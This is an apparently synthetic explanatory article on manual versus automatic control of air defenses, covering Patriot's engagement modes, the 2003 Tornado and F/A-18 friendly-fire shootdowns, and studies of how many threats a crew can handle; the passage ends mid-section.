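# Manual control of air defenses under mass attack, and whether switching off automation makes them safer

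## How air defenses are automated, and what going back to manual means

Air defenses find hostile aircraft, missiles and drones, usually by radar, and shoot them down with missiles or guns. At least 89 armed forces operate such systems, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Armed forces began using computers in air defense because faster aircraft, and then missiles, left gunners too little time to aim and react. Some systems can now complete every step from the first radar detection to the launch without a human decision.

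Automatic systems have also fired at friendly aircraft. Crews or commanders who distrust the automation often respond with manual reversion, which means withdrawing the system's authority to fire by itself so that people must approve or carry out each shot. This should reduce the number of friendly aircraft shot down by mistake. But people are slower than computers, and when attackers arrive faster than a crew can deal with them, the crew may miss some that the computer could have stopped. Whether manual reversion makes a defense safer or only exchanges one kind of loss for another depends first on exactly which functions the crew has taken over from the system.

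### One engagement, from detection to assessment

Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984, is a well-documented case. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a battery with one radar, up to eight launchers and a single crewed shelter, the engagement control station. Two operators sit at its consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other keeps the battery from shooting at friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters coordinates up to six batteries. The order of work has changed much less since then than the equipment has. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) lists the steps as surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment.

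Software steers the radar beam across an assigned sector, so nobody in the shelter has to search the sky for new objects. Once the software has a stable track, it reports the object to the battalion. A computer there checks whether other batteries are tracking the same object and sends back any identity they have already given it.

Classification then determines what kind of object the track is, such as a cruise missile, and identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. An error in one can cause an error in the other. Commanders generally treat any ballistic missile as hostile, as the U.S. Army notes, so if the software classifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the aircraft is also identified as hostile.

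The 1987 software kept a running score for each aircraft it tracked. It added points for behaving like a friend, such as flying along a safe-passage corridor, and subtracted points for behaving like an enemy, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming radars. Every few seconds it used the total to label the aircraft as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The crew selected one of three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert or war, so the same flight path could receive a different label under a different set.

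A hostile label is not yet permission to fire. Commanders also give each area a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none at all, though an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. For the tracks that remain eligible, the software works out which defended site each one endangers and how long the defense has left to respond:

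time to last launch = time until the target reaches the site − flight time of the interceptor

For illustration, if a target is 90 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the meeting point, the crew has 50 seconds to order the shot. A shot ordered at the end of that time would just catch the target at the edge of the site. The software ranks the tracks from most to least threatening, based on the danger to each site and other factors.

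Up to this point the two firing modes are identical.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search, detection, tracking | Software | Software |
| Classification | Software | Software |
| Identification | Software, unless the crew has chosen to label tracks by hand | Same |
| Threat ranking | Software fills the queue | Same |
| Decision to fire | An operator orders each engagement | Software engages from the queue unless an operator stops it |
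| Guidance to the target | Radar and computer; an operator can abort the missile | Same |
| Assessment | Operator or system judges whether the target is destroyed and, if time allows, whether to shoot again | Same |

In semi-automatic mode, the system still finds and tracks objects, and usually identifies them too. A separate switch controls whether identification is automatic. In 1987 the U.S. Army recommended leaving that switch on automatic, arguing that software labels tracks faster and more consistently than people do. The operator who orders the shot is therefore mostly judging the computer's label, using whatever outside information the crew has.

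Researchers disagree about how much human control that amounts to. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who had worked with air and missile defense for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as firmly "in the loop", because a person makes the decision. Bode and Watts put human approval of a machine-selected target one level lower, "on the loop", where people react to the machine's proposals. They add that when a system runs at machine speed, required approval can in practice become a veto with a time limit. Much of this disagreement is about time, since an operator can make a real decision with several minutes and a second source of information but mostly can't in five seconds.

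An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and Hawley's early studies supported the view that its algorithms were too "brittle" (too poor at handling unusual cases) for automatic fire at aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. Automatic fire became normal practice with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles gave people too little time to take a direct part in each engagement.

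Since the friendly-fire losses of 2003, the Army has chosen the engagement mode by type of target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Even in manual mode, the computer still detects and tracks targets. Because the mode depends on the target, a battery may be in both modes at once.

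### IFF and the two errors

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that cooperating aircraft answer with a coded reply. On Patriot, a valid reply to Mode 4, the secure military query, marks a track as a "true friend" even if the crew is labeling tracks by hand. The software doesn't engage friends, though an operator can revoke the label. A correct reply is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or faulty equipment at the battery may have missed its reply.

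A defense working from imperfect evidence can make two kinds of error. A leaker is an attacking missile or drone that gets past the defense. A false engagement is a shot at something that is not an enemy threat, and it is called friendly fire if the target belongs to one's own side or an ally. Planners expect some leakage, and the U.S. Army gives "less than 10-percent leakage" as an example of a design goal. Weapons control status is one way commanders trade one error against the other. Moving from "free" to "tight" spares unknown tracks, which include friends and may include attackers.

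The balance also depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the sky. Brookings reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had passed within view of a battery, and the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. In a mass attack with few friendly aircraft present, the same software with the same error rate would be right about nearly everything it flagged. Its record of mistakes when most aircraft are friendly is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a mass attack.

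### Four ways of going manual

"Going manual" can mean several things. The simplest is switching the firing mode from automatic to semi-automatic, so that the system keeps adding targets to its queue but fires only when an operator tells it to. Crews can also restrict automatic fire while leaving the rest of the system automatic. A weapons-hold area blocks it within one volume of airspace, and an "engage hold" order blocks it against a single track.

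Putting launchers in standby does not change the firing mode. The computer keeps selecting targets, but no launcher can fire until somebody returns it to ready status. Hawley thinks that commanders who chose this in 2003 wanted a "second look" before any engagement. But if the battery is still in automatic mode, an order to bring launchers to ready is in effect an order to fire at any eligible target the computer has waiting. An officer who has forgotten the mode can give that order while meaning only to prepare. One of the 2003 shootdowns happened this way.

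A commander can instead move engagement authority, the right to order a shot, up to a higher headquarters. Under centralized control, a battery must ask permission for each engagement, while under decentralized control the headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary. After the second shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire in Iraq, withheld that authority from the batteries even for self-defense. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. The U.S. Army has since written that authorization must be delegated to the lowest level possible. It generally exempts its short-range weapons against drones, rockets and mortar rounds from the chain of approvals, because those engagements cannot wait. Moving authority upward does not necessarily add a human decision, because in the 1987 design the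 battalion's computer could engage automatically through a battery under centralized control.

The most drastic option is to switch the system off. On Patriot, a single control called "radiate disable" stops the radar from searching, tracking and sending IFF queries, and destroys any of the battery's missiles already in flight. This prevents the battery from making false engagements, but also from defending anything. It is a stretch to call this manual control, since the crew has nothing left to control. Crews also silence radars for reasons other than distrust of the automation, chiefly to hide from missiles that home in on radar emissions.

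Crews may also have to operate manually because a computer or data link has failed, in which case they do by hand whatever they still can. If a U.S. Army unit loses all contact with higher headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for opening fire, within the existing rules. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", referring to the unit's independence, not the machine's. This kind of breakdown pushes authority down the chain of command, whereas distrust of automation tends to push it up. If attackers get through because of a breakdown, that is evidence about the equipment or the enemy's skill at damaging it, not evidence against a policy of holding automation back. A report that a crew was "in manual" is therefore of little use without the reason.

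### Misuse and disuse

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automation in aircraft and elsewhere. By "use" they mean that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine badly or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as its common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is, and operators who have sat through enough false alarms stop listening. (Parasuraman and Riley also define "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for what that does to the people who remain.)

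Disuse is best understood as holding back automation that would have improved the outcome. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes it simply as under-use, which implies a correct amount of use. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits these could have brought. Where the automation performs worse than the crew, holding it back is good judgment. The Army's early ban on automatic fire was therefore not disuse if Hawley was right that the algorithms were brittle.

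The right level of automation also depends on what is in the air. Semi-automatic mode may suit a battery through weeks of friendly traffic but amount to disuse, meaning too little reliance on automation, on a night when fifty missiles arrive together.

### The argument in four premises

The case against manual reversion under mass attack runs as follows:

1. Automation errs, and people who know this withdraw its authority to fire.
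2. A crew can decide and order only so many engagements in a given time (its crew capacity).
3. Some attacks exceed that capacity.
4. Beyond that point, the extra leakers cost more than the false engagements that manual control avoids.

As early as 2017, Hawley wrote that operators may be "too closely on-the-loop" in a saturation attack, one that brings more threats at once than the defense can engage in the time available. He meant that they trust the automation too little and deny it the latitude the situation demands, which he called the flip side of over-trust. The remark carries some weight because it comes from Hawley, in a paper that mostly warns against trusting Patriot's automatic mode. But he did not develop the point. He wrote that crews "could be overwhelmed" without saying at how many missiles, and did not weigh the threats that would get through against the friendly aircraft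 that closer human control would save.

The second premise is close to a truism, but its importance depends on how many engagements a crew can handle in the time that an attack allows. If the crew can handle thirty, the third premise describes rare catastrophes, but if it can handle only three, the premise describes fairly common attacks. The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. It requires that automation would have stopped the extra attackers, which is false if the launchers were empty or the radar had already reached its limit, because the same attackers would then get through in either mode. It also requires some way of weighing the deaths of an aircrew against the damage done by attackers that get through. The argument also assumes that the crew is still in manual when the attack comes. If people could hold automation back in quiet hours and hand control over within seconds of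 the first warning, they would get most of the protection against friendly fire while letting few extra attackers through.

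## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the attempts to restore human control

After a Patriot mistakenly shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some American Patriot units responded with a compromise of this kind. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so that a single order would restore its ability to fire. Less than two weeks after the first shootdown, with the compromise in place, another Patriot shot down an American aircraft.

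### How automatic fire became the habit

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system whose operators did little more than authorize the computer to run the battle. Hawley considers this a reasonable design for a nuclear war, in which commanders would have tolerated very high risks. Patriot had almost no middle setting. In automatic mode, its operators could stop an engagement but had few ways to influence how the software arrived at it.

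This mattered because the software was brittle. It compared a track's flight profile, IFF response and other characteristics with stored criteria. If the track met the criteria for a missile, the software labeled it a missile, even if a person who knew what else was flying would have found the result odd.

Patriot crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War but shot none down, and the Army grew confident in automatic mode. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on it, which by his own account had no effect. Later tests supported his warning by showing that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the people who trained the crews did not learn of it. By 2002, Army guidance made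 automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

### The Tornado

Patriot units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The deployment included up to 40 American batteries and 22 from allied countries.

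Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew fired after an IFF query brought no reply.

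The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, so they matched a very wide range of flight paths. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. A complete power failure might have kept the Tornado from answering on Mode 1 as well, but the board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they lacked the wider air picture that might have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

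The board also criticized the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. It found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. Hawley, in an aside about ballistic missiles, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. It also makes the loss look more avoidable, since the crew could have made a radio call in a minute but hardly in ten seconds.

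U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Accounts differ on whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode. Breaking Defense says it was. Hawley, in a letter that Armed Forces Journal printed as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), describes the shootdowns in general as mistakes by a system in automatic mode. But Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. They are presumably referring to the Tornado, because Patriots shot down only two aircraft and there is good evidence that the second battery was in automatic mode.

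The British findings fit the semi-automatic version better because they describe a crew that launched the missile and could have delayed firing. In automatic mode, the crew would instead have been choosing whether to stop the system from firing. However, neither the published British summary nor the Defense Science Board gives the mode. The Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", but it was describing the force as a whole. The word "autonomous" has probably added to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was missing, but the British report uses the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Most likely, a person decided to fire because the system had mislabeled the aircraft, although the public record doesn't prove it.

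### Standby and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had launchers put in standby, but the automatic engagement mode stayed on, according to both Breaking Defense and Hawley. The Breaking Defense article describes the change as taking the Patriots "off automatic fire", which sounds like a ban on automatic mode. Standby may not have been used everywhere, since in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) Hawley calls it standard practice in "some" units.

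On April 2, a Patriot battalion was in the Karbala area of central Iraq, where it had moved to protect advancing troops against threatened chemical attacks. Two U.S. Navy F/A-18 fighters were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. Larry Lewis, an analyst who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot, reconstructs the events in a 2018 paper for CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy. An American early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknowns, because its tracks were not linked to those of the early-warning aircraft.

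Then Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Lewis writes that the software misclassified the leading jet. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with the jet only nearby. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries close together might have caused such interference by picking up one another's radar signals. This could have created false targets that the system then matched with real aircraft.

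More than one battery made the mistake. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a missile to the battalion's command center, which labeled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading toward the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the other. If Postol is right about the interference, this confidence was misplaced, because two batteries with the same fault cannot independently confirm each other's reports.

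The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that carries its own seeker and destroys a target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked onto the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

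The Washington Post's summary differs on one important point. It has the command center ordering the launch of two missiles, which would mean that the officers intended to fire. Hawley's version is more convincing. Lewis independently describes an order to change the launchers' status, followed a few seconds later by automatic fire. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, and the stated fault was failing to terminate the engagement after launch. If the director had deliberately ordered the launch, the board would more naturally have objected to the order. (Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, and Central Command decided against any discipline.)

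Standby provided a pause in which somebody could have taken the "second look" that commanders wanted, but nobody did. According to Lewis, the operator did not examine the track before giving the order and had not been following the available information about the jets, which included signs that they were friendly.

### The Air Force takes over the decision to fire

The Air Force responded by withdrawing the batteries' engagement authority, including the right of self-defense under which a Patriot crew had fired at the Tornado. From then on, every shot needed specific permission from Air Force controllers.

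There was a good argument for requiring permission to fire. In both shootdowns the battery lacked information that others had. Air Force controllers were better placed to know where friendly aircraft were, and an early-warning aircraft had correctly identified the F/A-18s. A request for permission might have exposed the error in time.

The objection is the one behind Hawley's phrase "out of the fight": permission may come too late to stop a real ballistic missile. The number of extra missiles that such a rule lets through is roughly:

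extra leakers = missiles that arrive × share that arrive before permission does × share that Patriot would have stopped

Suppose nine more missiles had come and Patriot would have stopped them all, except that permission to fire arrived too late for six. The rule would have let those six through. In fact, no more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule let none through. That would have been true whether permission took five seconds or five minutes, so the quiet end of the war is no evidence that the rule was safe.

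The war also did not test how many missiles a crew can handle at once, because the nine ballistic-missile engagements were spread over about a month. Under the new rules, a single missile could have gotten through if permission to fire came too slowly, even if the crew had nothing else to do.

### Eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Hawley counts nine as successes against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, as friendly fire. The Defense Science Board found that other sensors had confirmed eight of the successes, and it judged the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life.

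Iraq fired more missiles than those nine. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. According to the Defense Science Board, only nine missiles threatened areas that Patriot had been told to defend. The two counts are compatible, but nine out of nine is Patriot's success rate against the missiles it engaged, not the share of all Iraqi missiles that it stopped.

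The 18 percent figure also depends on the mix of targets, so it needs similar care. Had the Patriots made 98 successful intercepts, the same two errors would have been 2 percent of engagements, and the same three airmen would have died. The Patriots shot down two aircraft in the war's 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. A commander deciding whether to trust the system's shots needs the error rate per engagement, while a pilot about to fly past a battery cares more about the rate per sortie.

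The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success" but judged its operating protocol a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. The protocol was largely automatic, which the board said heavy missile attacks would require. In Iraq, however, crews faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The board therefore recommended more operator oversight and control.

This recommendation doesn't fit well with the board's own reasoning. The board expected future wars to be more demanding, with Patriots fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would have the least time to exercise more control in those conditions, and the board's unclassified summary doesn't explain how they would manage it.

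### What the Army changed

The most direct fix was a new control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby. It separates preparing to fire from agreeing to fire, so an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement while it is on. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that it has the same operational effect as standby "but without the downside", and describes it as a step back from fully automatic engagement.

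The Army also added oversight to the chain of people and equipment involved in firing a missile. One proposal was a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, similar to the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. It would move the decision to fire from the two operators in a battery's shelter to a team with a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army still had to show that the center would improve decisions and could make them in time.

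The Army's first large test combined the center with new software written to correct many of the faults of 2003. Simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The result is hard to interpret because the crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected standard, and poor training could have hidden the benefits of a good design.

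Training changed less than the equipment did. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught crews how to question the system's labels. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people out of crew jobs before they became proficient. When tests did not follow a script, errors like those of 2003 still occurred. The Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

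Some of the remedies reduce friendly fire without delaying a shot at a real missile. The British board's reviewing commander recommended changing the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning, and checking IFF after every takeoff. The Defense Science Board wanted to fix the military IFF query, which had "performed very poorly", and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. But switching to manual control lowers the risk of friendly fire partly by raising the risk of firing too late at a real missile.

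### Whether standby made things worse

Whether the half-measure killed Lieutenant White depends on what one compares it with. If the launchers had been ready and the system in automatic mode, as before the Tornado loss, Patriot would probably have fired at the false track even sooner than it did with the launchers on standby.

Commanders had a sound reason to want a delay before firing. The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, and a crew that had to ready its launchers first might have waited long enough. But requiring that step was a poor way to create a delay, because it did not ensure that anybody would check the track before the delay ended.

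Standby was more dangerous than true semi-automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready fires nothing, and an operator must still order the shot. With standby, the order to bring the launchers to ready also fired them, though it sounded like an order only to prepare them. The risk was greatest in an emergency, when an officer would be rushing to prepare the launchers and least likely to remember the mode.

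This lesson rests on a single incident and on Hawley's account of what the tactical director intended. If the officers meant to launch, as The Washington Post's summary implies, semi-automatic mode would only have added one more approval from people already convinced they saw a missile. The Army's decision to build Weapon Safe is some further evidence that the trap was real.

### How much of the distrust was justified

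In both shootdowns, the software first mislabeled the aircraft. The Army had seen it make such errors in tests before the war, so commanders who distrusted its labels were right to do so. Their crews also had little means of judging the software. In the information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the Army's air-defense school noted that general knowledge of the data used to set up a Patriot, and of how it affected the battle, was "minimal". Patriot sites in different countries had not shared information about anomalies.

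Along with the software, a dead transponder, missing IFF codes and absent communications equipment contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. People working entirely by hand would have had the same gaps. Against real ballistic missiles, the automation did well, with at least eight successes in nine engagements. The war gave commanders good reason to doubt that Patriot could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, but little reason to doubt its ability to hit missiles.

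A crew cannot easily act on one of these judgments without the other. The Army's later policy of engaging aircraft manually and ballistic missiles automatically separates the two only if the system labels its targets correctly, which it failed to do in 2003. The policy alone would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot was firing at what it had labeled a ballistic missile.

The Air Force's ban applied regardless of how a target was labeled, so it protected friendly pilots most reliably, but it would also have done the most harm if missiles had kept coming. Aircraft were flying more than a thousand sorties a day, and only about one threatening missile was arriving every three days, so the ban was a defensible response to events up to then. But coalition commanders feared chemical warheads, and one such missile could have killed many more people than the two mistaken engagements did.

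## How much time a crew has, and how many threats it can handle

The harm from a slow approval depends on how many seconds the crew has before the last useful shot and how many it spends on each decision. The threat's speed and the geometry of the engagement determine the time available. The time crews need is harder to establish because it can only be measured by watching them work.

### The time budget

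A crew's time budget runs from the detection of a threat to the last moment at which a shot can still stop it. Against anything that flies low, the budget starts late because the Earth is round, and even a very powerful radar cannot see a missile below the horizon. The usual approximation for the distance at which a target comes into view is:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in meters

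The formula adds the distance from the antenna to the horizon and the distance from the horizon to the target. From a height h, the horizon is √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. Engineers use a radius of about 8,500 km, a third larger than the real one, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward. That gives a distance of 4.12√h kilometers, with h in meters.

Take a ship with its antenna 16 m above the sea and a missile skimming the waves at 4 m. The square roots are 4 and 2, so the missile comes into view at 24.7 km. It then has to fly from the detection range d to the closest distance r at which the ship can safely destroy it. As in the Patriot calculation, the interceptor's own flight time comes off the total. If the threat flies at speed v and the interceptor at speed u:

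time to latest launch = (d − r)/v − r/u

Suppose r is 2 km and the interceptor flies at 900 m/s, so it takes about two seconds to reach the meeting point. The crew then has about 73 seconds against a missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, 23 seconds against a missile flying at 900 m/s, and about 450 seconds against a drone flying at 50 m/s.

A crew would have less time than these figures suggest, because the radar needs several looks at an object before the software has a stable track, and an interceptor takes time to accelerate. Firing at the last second also leaves no time for a second shot. Suppose the crew wants to keep that option and needs five seconds to see whether the first shot missed. Against the slower missile, it must order the first shot within about 64 seconds, which is a small loss of time. Against the faster missile, it has only nine seconds, because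 the first interception has to happen 8.5 km out and the interceptor takes more than nine seconds to get there.

A better-placed radar can add far more time than a faster crew can. An early-warning aircraft at 9,000 m could in principle detect the same wave-skimming missile from about 400 km away, which would give the ship's crew 22 minutes instead of 73 seconds. Its radar would need enough power to pick out the missile over the sea, and someone would have to pass the track to the ship. A unit with poor communications, like the battery that shot down the Tornado, gets little of that extra time.

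### When hypersonic weapons leave less time

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1,700 m/s near the ground. Air defenses have faced such speeds for decades, because ballistic missiles reach them too. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile must launch at a speed of at least √(gR) to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It comes down at about the same speed. For a range of 300 km, that is about 1,700 m/s.

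The distance at which the defense first detects a weapon can matter more than the weapon's speed. A hypersonic cruise missile at an altitude of 25 km is above the horizon out to more than 600 km, so the radar's power limits how far away it can be detected. If a battery's radar detects it at 200 km, the formula gives the crew about 114 seconds, assuming the same interceptor and the same closest distance as before. The wave-skimming missile left only 73 seconds, although it flew at less than a fifth of the speed.

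A hypersonic glider gives a crew less time than a ballistic missile when it stays below the radar's horizon for longer. A ballistic missile may climb to 200 km, where a ground radar could detect it from about 1,900 km away. A glider at 40 km stays below the horizon until it is about 840 km away. At 3 km/s, that leaves less than five minutes until it arrives instead of more than ten. This affects only radars with enough range to detect targets that far away, so a battery whose radar reaches 200 km gets the same warning of either weapon.

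A missile that can maneuver can leave a crew less time to decide, even when it is detected early. Once a ballistic missile's engine has stopped, software can predict where it will land, so a crew can decide to engage it long before the last useful shot. If a weapon can turn, the crew may not know its target until later. If the crew in the cruise-missile example cannot tell whether its own site is the target until the missile is 60 km away, only 32 of the 114 seconds remain. The crew could fire earlier, but it would then use interceptors on missiles heading for other targets.

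### What the crew does with the time

The most direct public figure from combat comes from the American destroyer USS Carney, which spent months in the Red Sea shooting down missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. To engage an anti-ship ballistic missile, the crew had to detect it, judge whether it was coming toward the ship and was within range of the ship's weapons, and make sure that no sailors were on deck. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that the whole sequence took "nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024).

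Robertson may have meant the time the crew took or the time the missiles allowed, but the two are close for a crew that succeeded. If people need that long for each engagement and handle threats one at a time, dividing the time available by the time per decision gives a rough estimate of how many threats a crew can handle. The table applies this estimate to threats that all cross the horizon at the same time.

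| Threat | Time budget | Engagements at 20 seconds each | Engagements at 9 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 900 m/s | 23 s | 1 | 2 |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 73 s | 3 | 8 |
| Drone at 50 m/s | 450 s | 22 | 50 |

By this estimate, a handful of fast, low missiles arriving together would take up all of a crew's time, as would dozens of slow drones. The real number for drones is probably lower, because Robertson's figure was for ballistic missiles, which are easy to recognize. An officer quoted in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said that a missile coming out of Yemen at high speed is plainly a missile, but drones "just act like airplanes", which can be friendly.

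Between 10 and 20 sailors keep watch in a warship's combat information center, the room from which they fight the ship. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz how they check an unknown track. They select it on the display, query it, compare it with what they expect to be flying, and then check again, because the radar or the sailors may have swapped the tracks of a drone and a nearby jet. The captain called this hard with a couple of aircraft, "really hard" with 15, and harder still with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Ships must also agree on each track's identity, because one ship can force an identity onto the shared data link even if another disagrees.

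The threats that give a crew the most time also tend to take the longest to handle. A crew has minutes to deal with a drone, for example, but may spend much of that time identifying it.

The Carney's record doesn't show that people can keep up with a mass attack. In its largest fight, on October 19, 2023, the ship shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over 10 hours, according to *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024). That is an average of one every 32 minutes, though some may have come close together. Even at 20 seconds each, a crew could in theory handle three a minute.

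### Measured crews

Navies ran into the limits of manual work soon after the Second World War, when sailors still marked radar contacts with grease pencils. In 1948 exercises, British crews facing simulated jet attacks could plot and engage about 12 simultaneous raids, a raid being one aircraft or a group flying together. Above 20 raids, their organization broke down. This account comes from *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* by David Boslaugh, a retired U.S. Navy captain who worked on the computer system that replaced the grease pencils.

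Crews did about as badly in American exercises in 1950. They failed to record a quarter of the attackers and assigned a gun or fighter to only about three quarters of the rest. That is about 56 percent of all attackers, so about 44 percent would have met no defense. Boslaugh takes these results from a later book on missile cruisers and gives few details of how the navies ran the exercises, so the numbers are best read as rough thresholds.

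Some of the time went to noticing new targets, as a laboratory test from the same year shows. In *Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance*, Lefford and Taubman (1950) put four naval officers at radar displays in a mock-up of an early-warning aircraft. Fifteen targets appeared one by one over half an hour, and the officers had to report each new one immediately. They noticed a new target in 6 seconds when the screen was empty, but took 81 seconds when 14 targets were already showing, which is longer than the whole time available against the 300 m/s missile. They marked about five positions a minute whether the screen was busy or quiet, so they returned to each target less often as the number of targets grew.

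The U.S. Navy responded with the Naval Tactical Data System, which used digital computers to keep the plot and share it between ships. Although the system did not fire weapons by itself, some officers about to take command of ships equipped with it told the project office in 1962 that they would not turn it on.

The U.S. Army later tried to find the point at which a crew should hand over to the computer. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment* (Jorgensen and Strub, 1979) reports a 1975 experiment with a prototype of the AN/TSQ-73, a command van that coordinated several missile batteries. Its software could assign targets to batteries automatically, but the researchers had the crews do this manually. One operator identified each aircraft, and a second chose a battery to engage it. Three crews, each with one officer and two enlisted soldiers, worked two hours a night for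 six nights against simulated waves of different sizes.

On average, a crew needed 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a battery to it. An aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers 62 km in that time. Identification slowed steadily, at about two extra seconds for each aircraft in the wave:

identification time in seconds = 60.3 + 2.05 × number of aircraft

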